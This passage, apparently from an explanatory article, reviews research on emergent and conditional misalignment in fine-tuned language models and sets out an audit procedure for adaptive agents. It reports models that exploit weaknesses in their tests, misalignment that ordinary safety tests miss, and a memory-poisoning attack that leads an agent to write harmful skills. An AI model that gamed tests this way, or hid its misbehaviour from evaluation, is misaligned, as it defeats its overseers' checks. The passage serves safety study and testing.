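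Some of their other results don't fit a simple sum. In models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight contrary examples made the persona more likely. The researchers think this happened because the question-and-answer format initially resembled the fine-tuning data. In another model, trained to show the persona only in a certain context, contrary examples in that context reduced how often it appeared from 60% to 0%, while the same kind of examples outside that context raised the rate to 72%. The model would therefore need separate odds for each context.

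Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide a more direct case of a prompt working against fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests:

| Model | Told to refuse | No instruction | Told to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 26.2% | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning and instructions both changed how often the model accepted, and neither fully cancelled the other. This broadly agrees with the shared account, but the rates of 0% and 100% are too extreme to show whether the two shifts are additive.

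Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and prompting work differently. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a model's answers became less harmful with distance from that code. Prompting with eight harmful demonstrations, or with an instruction to be evil, produced no such consistent pattern. But the comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen.

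Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They then had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used the probe to score false claims that people of the time believed. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting also barely changed how the model represented truth. In a model with emergent misalignment, the scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

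The models' behaviour differed in the same way. After making a false claim and hearing that many experts disagreed, the role-playing model defended it 14% of the time and the misaligned model 56%. The two models made different kinds of claims, which may explain part of the gap. The amount of training probably doesn't explain it, because emergent misalignment still had the larger effect when the researchers trained both kinds of model on equally large datasets. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds as well as to whether the model treats it as true.

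These results suggest that the difference probably doesn't depend only on whether a model is prompted or fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on a historical character resembled prompting more than it resembled emergent misalignment, so the content of the training data also matters. The formula may predict which persona appears, but two models with the same odds of adopting a persona could differ in how firmly they maintain its claims.

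### When the harm appears only in familiar contexts

One remedy for emergent misalignment is to train on harmless examples too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 of them fully suppressed the effect after training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports rapid recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After those differences were removed, recovery was no longer almost immediate.

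In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that such remedies can hide misalignment without removing it. They asked models the usual questions, first in the ordinary way and then in contexts that resembled the training data. Misalignment that appears only in the second case is called conditional misalignment. The first row shows the original effect without a remedy, as measured in the earlier work:

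| Remedy | Model | Ordinary contexts | Contexts like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Giving a legitimate purpose in the training requests | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% of questions in contexts like the training data. The last row also qualifies the result of the original control experiment, in which a legitimate purpose seemed to prevent the problem. That remedy worked much better with GPT-4o, leaving a rate of only 0.3%.

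The two-weight example suggests why harmless data can have this effect. If the training mixture also includes harmless answers in other contexts, the best solution is s = 0 and n = 1, so the model behaves badly in contexts like the harmful data and well elsewhere. If the harmless training comes afterwards, it returns s to 0 but leaves n at 0.2. The model then still behaves badly in contexts like the harmful data, but less so than with mixing. The measured rates follow the same order, although a real network has many more ways to separate contexts.

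The harm depended on context, but in a familiar one the models gave dangerous advice and expressed extreme views on many subjects. A test of the request sorter that used ordinary questions might therefore find nothing wrong, even though messages that resembled its bad training examples could still bring out the behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction and behave normally without it. The method generally reduced misalignment in ordinary use, but the behaviour could return when the instruction was present. GPT-4.1, trained in this way on false answers to trivia questions, was misaligned 21.6% of the time with the instruction present. The rate was 11.6% when it trained on false answers it had written itself.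 Including written reasoning in the training data also helped another model but did not remove the effect.

A KL penalty instead limits how much the model changes outside the training context. Zhao and colleagues used one while training models on coding tasks by reinforcement learning. Without it, the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the tests in 42% to 55% of cases. With it, they did so in at most 0.2% of cases under every prompt tested, while still becoming more accurate at the tasks. Dubiński and colleagues did not test such penalties. In the two-weight example, a penalty that covers only other contexts would again give s = 0 and n = 1, so it could leave conditional harm too.

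Stopping fine-tuning earlier may avoid some of the change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models mastered the fine-tuning task before they became misaligned. A developer could save copies of the model during training and keep the earliest one that does the task well enough. The developer would have to compare the copies both in ordinary contexts and in ones that resemble the training data.

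Chat tests may leave out the contexts that matter most for agents. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to exploit their training tasks. Safety training on chat conversations removed their misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

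## Testing an adapting agent before and during use

A good average score can hide harm that appears only in familiar contexts, or an agent that ignores its support set. A developer can look for these problems by changing one thing at a time and comparing the agent's individual answers as well as its score. This requires three separate sets of requests: the support set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that has not been used to make any choice.

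| Step | Result to look out for | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the unadapted model | It is already near the target | The examples can add little |
| 2. Adapt, then score on the same held-out queries | No gain, or a loss | The model ignores the examples, or follows them badly |
| 3. Remove or replace the support set | The answers hardly change | The model ignores the examples, or already knew the task |
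| 4. Drop one example at a time | One removal changes many answers | The agent relies heavily on that example |
| 5. Reorder the examples | Many answers change | An accident of the prompt affects the result |
| 6. Vary K, the number of examples | Accuracy falls as K grows | The prompt is too long, or the step size suits a different K |
| 7. Test shifted tasks | Accuracy drops sharply | The adaptation works only near the support set |
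| 8. Rerun safety and general-ability tests | More failures than before | Adaptation has changed behaviour outside the task |

Steps 1 and 2 should use the same queries so that the developer can count corrections and new errors separately. A rise in accuracy from 78% to 86% could come from 8 corrections and no new errors per hundred queries, or from 20 corrections and 12 new errors.

### Repeats and rewordings

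A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Before comparing two versions of an agent, the developer should run one version twice and count how many answers change. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual agent tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats, although the average scores agreed closely across repeats.

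In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all four variants in a group.

The benchmark consists of single-turn questions and does not test adaptation, but the firm could easily reuse its method. It could write a group of four versions of each test request, run each version several times, and count the groups that the agent always sorts correctly, both before and after the agent adapts. Average accuracy can't replace this count. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 groups completely right and 20 completely wrong, for 80% accuracy. If, after adapting, it gets 60 groups completely right and misses one version in each of the other 40, accuracy rises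 to 90% but the count falls from 80 to 60.

### Removing and replacing examples

For a prompted model, removing the whole support set only repeats step 1, so the new information in step 3 comes from replacing it. The replacement should have the same length and format but the wrong content.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran such tests on four designs of agent with an experience memory. Swapping full records of past runs for irrelevant ones usually made the agents much worse. Swapping short lessons for irrelevant text, or even for strings of symbols, often made little difference. For one design that stored only lessons, removing them hurt performance on four sets of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols did little harm. A drop after removal therefore doesn't prove that an agent was using the content of the examples.

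Step 4 takes little compute for a prompted agent. With eight examples and 400 test requests, it requires 3,200 more answers. Removing one example at a time can miss an accidental pattern that several examples share. If two refund requests both mention a Saturday, the agent may keep the Saturday rule when either one is removed. The developer should also remove groups of examples that share a word, a customer or a date.

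With MAML, leaving out an example means repeating the inner loop. For one step on the average loss over K examples, leaving out example i moves the adapted weights by

α(gᵢ − ḡ)/(K − 1)

where gᵢ is that example's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient. An example whose gradient is far from the average therefore has the most effect on the weights, though not necessarily on the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning needs a new training run for each omitted example, with the same random seed.

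Dropping entries one at a time is too slow for a memory with thousands of them. *TICDA* (2026) estimates each example's influence without rerunning the model, by fitting a simple regression to the model's internal representations. One score flags examples whose labels the rest of the context doesn't support, and another flags examples whose removal should lower the error on validation queries. The method is for models that read tables of data in context, so before using it on a language model, a developer would have to compare its estimates with the effects of actually removing examples.

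### Order and number of examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put each of ten sets of demonstrations into ten orders and scored every combination on the same 500 questions. Developers can use this design for step 5. Across the small GPT-5-nano and open models with up to 27 billion weights, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points between orders and 2.3 between sets. If two prompts differ in accuracy by less than the spread between orders, the developer has little reason to prefer either.

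The firm can find a good order for its examples by trial. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on validation questions recovered over 98% of the accuracy of the best order tested, and about 250 questions were enough. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another, so the firm would have to repeat the search whenever its task changed.

Comparing scores alone can miss a large effect. Weber and colleagues found two groups of instructions that both gave high accuracy but led to very different predictions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

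κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two prompts each put 80% of requests into one category and 10% into each of two others, they would agree on 66% of requests by chance. An observed agreement of 90% is then less impressive than it looks, because it gives κ = 0.71.

The developer can skip step 5 for MAML if each inner step uses the whole support set. The result of fine-tuning in small batches can depend on the order of the examples, so the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds.

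For step 6, which examples are used at each K matters as much as how many there are. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) prompted five models with about 3 to 9 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples worked as well as or better than larger sets, though this depended on the model and dataset. When the prompt contained only one example, that example's label significantly affected most models' accuracy. A one-example test of the request sorter should therefore use an example from each category in turn.

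### Shifted tasks and safety tests

Step 7 should change the inputs and the rule separately. The firm could first test the agent on messages from a new group of customers, sorted by the usual rule, and then on familiar messages under a changed rule. If the agent does poorly only with the new customers, more varied wording in the examples may help. If it does poorly under the changed rule, it needs examples that contradict the old rule.

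Step 8 compares the adapted and unadapted models on the same safety questions. Dubiński and colleagues show how to write questions that could reveal conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. For the request sorter, each safety question could likewise have an ordinary version and one written like a customer's message.

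Examples that look harmless need this test too. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on well-behaved answers made four small models more misaligned, mainly on questions from the same area as the training data, while broad alignment tests showed no considerable increase. Both results are about fine-tuning without MAML, but the paired questions work equally well for MAML and prompting.

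The general-ability tests should include tasks the agent must still do after adapting, such as following a format or answering a simple question. They should also include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because an agent can pass a safety test by refusing everything.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. The firm gives its request sorter eight examples and written instructions, which say that requests about swollen batteries go to the safety desk. The firm then tests the sorter on 400 new requests, 16 of which mention a swollen battery.

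| Prompt | All 400 correct | 16 battery requests correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 312 (78%) | 13 |
| Instructions and all eight examples | 344 (86%) | 5 |
| Without example 6 | 334 (83.5%) | 14 |
| Without any one of the others | 338 to 347 | 5 or 6 |

Removing example 6 changes 100 of the 400 decisions. Removing any other example changes between 4 and 14, and running the full prompt a second time changes 5. The effect of removing example 6 is not visible in the first column, where adaptation looks successful and the example looks mildly useful.

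The firm checks the 100 changed decisions and finds that 50 are right only with example 6, 40 are right only without it, and 10 are wrong either way. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average hardly changes. With all eight examples, the agent makes 56 errors, 50 of them among these 100 requests. It sorts the other 300 with 98% accuracy.

The clerk put example 6, a complaint about a phone that won't charge, in "Refund/Exchange". The agent now sends almost every message about a faulty device there, including those about swollen batteries. Checking labels would not have found the problem, because example 6 is labeled correctly.

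A large influence can be appropriate. If an example were the only one from a category that covered a quarter of requests, it might rightly control a quarter of the decisions. But half of the decisions that example 6 controls are wrong, and some of the errors are dangerous. The firm could keep example 6 and add two contrasting ones, a phone with a swollen battery and a question about a phone's delivery. It would then need new test requests, because it has used the 400 to choose the examples.

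### Why the support set cannot certify safety

The agent has adapted to its eight examples, so its success on them is little evidence of how it will handle new requests. Even eight independent successes would be weak evidence, because an agent that fails 31% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all eight trials.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the firm needs this chance to be at most 5% when p = 0.01:

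0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 trials without a failure. If the firm plans to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

The trials must also represent the kind of request the claim is about. In the audit, 4% of requests mentioned a swollen battery, so 299 random requests would include only about 12 of them. Testing a claim about battery requests therefore requires 299 requests of that kind. Rewordings of the same message don't count as independent trials. If the 299 came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.6 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 47 independent requests, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%.

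The result applies to the version that the firm tested, with its particular weights, prompt and memory. If the agent later stores a new example, its failure rate may change, and the old trials can't measure the change. They can still support a limit:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions that changed

If the same decision has the same consequences, an update can add failures only where it changes a decision. An update that changes 5% of decisions therefore raises a 1% upper limit on the failure rate to 6%. The firm can measure the share of changed decisions by running both versions on recent requests, without paying a clerk to label them. To show that this share is below 1%, both versions must make the same decision on each of another 299 requests. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined 2% limit on the failure rate holds with at least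 90% confidence.

Testing many versions also makes it more likely that an unreliable one will pass. A version that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. If the firm tries 20 such versions with new requests each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The firm should therefore record every attempt and give the chosen version a final test.

### What can be inspected and undone

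People can read prompts and memories, which is an advantage over weight changes. But deleting them may not remove all of their content if the agent has used them to write anything else.

| Where the change is | What to log | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including the order of examples | Restore the old text | Runs that the agent stored while using the new text |
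| Experience memory | Each entry's source, uses and later summaries | Delete the entry and whatever came from it | Copies and rules that the log missed |
| Weights after fine-tuning | Training data, settings and saved weights | Load the earlier version | Memories that the changed model wrote |
| Weights after MAML's inner loop | Starting weights, support set and step settings | Return to the starting weights | Memories that the adapted model wrote |

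If MAML adapts from the same starting weights for every task, the developer can remove a bad example and repeat the inner loop. After a long series of fine-tuning updates, the developer has to load weights saved before the bad example and repeat the later training without it, because there is no simple way to subtract one example's effect from the weights.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence about whether developers can repair everything that came from a bad memory. It cites an attack called SkillJack, in which harmful records lead an agent to write a reusable skill. Deleting the original records did not stop 80% of the attacks that had worked through such a skill.

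They recommend isolating a suspect entry and tracing what came from it before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence. Afterwards, the developer should repeat the request that caused the failure and check the surviving summaries, skills and caches. A report on the repair should list any places that nobody could check.

Recording where a memory entry came from can also prevent failures. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent's memory kept a label showing what each source had permission to authorise. With these labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0% in 350 pairs of cases, and success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. The experiment didn't test repair.

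### When to retest, roll back or stop

Retesting should start early. In their experiments with experience from harmless tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured safety after every 20 steps of learning. Harmful behaviour rose sharply in the early stages, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. A monthly test of the underlying model would not have detected this decline, because only the memory had changed.

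Chen and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions of the agent on a fixed set of probes before accepting an update. The developer should also compare each new version with the original, because twenty updates that each change 1% of decisions could together change 20%. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar release process, with replays of past incidents, deliberate attacks, and checks on both hazardous and harmless tasks. The part of the system that proposes an update should not be the only check on it.

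Most of this published practice consists of recommendations, and there is much less evidence from agents in real use. For the request sorter, it could lead to rules like these, where the 2% limit is only an illustration:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new prompt, model version or sorting rule, or 20 new memories | Retest before using the change |
| An update changes more than 2% of decisions on the fixed probes | Have a person read the changed decisions before accepting it |
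| The new version fails a safety test that the saved version passes | Roll back and isolate the new entries |
| The failure returns, or nobody can trace its source | Stop adapting and use the last version that passed |
| No saved version passes | Send those requests to a person |

Between tests, a clerk can check a random sample of the agent's decisions. If the true failure rate were 1%, four or more failures in 100 decisions would occur only about 2% of the time, so four would be a good reason to roll back. A single swollen battery sent to the wrong desk should also be enough reason to roll back.

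Rolling back also removes useful learning. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists this as an open problem and recommends giving memories expiry dates and recording their origin. The firm could restore the saved version, then add the later examples back in small groups, testing each group. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that restoring software can't undo physical harm. Updates to an agent that controls a robot therefore need to be tested before they reach the machine.
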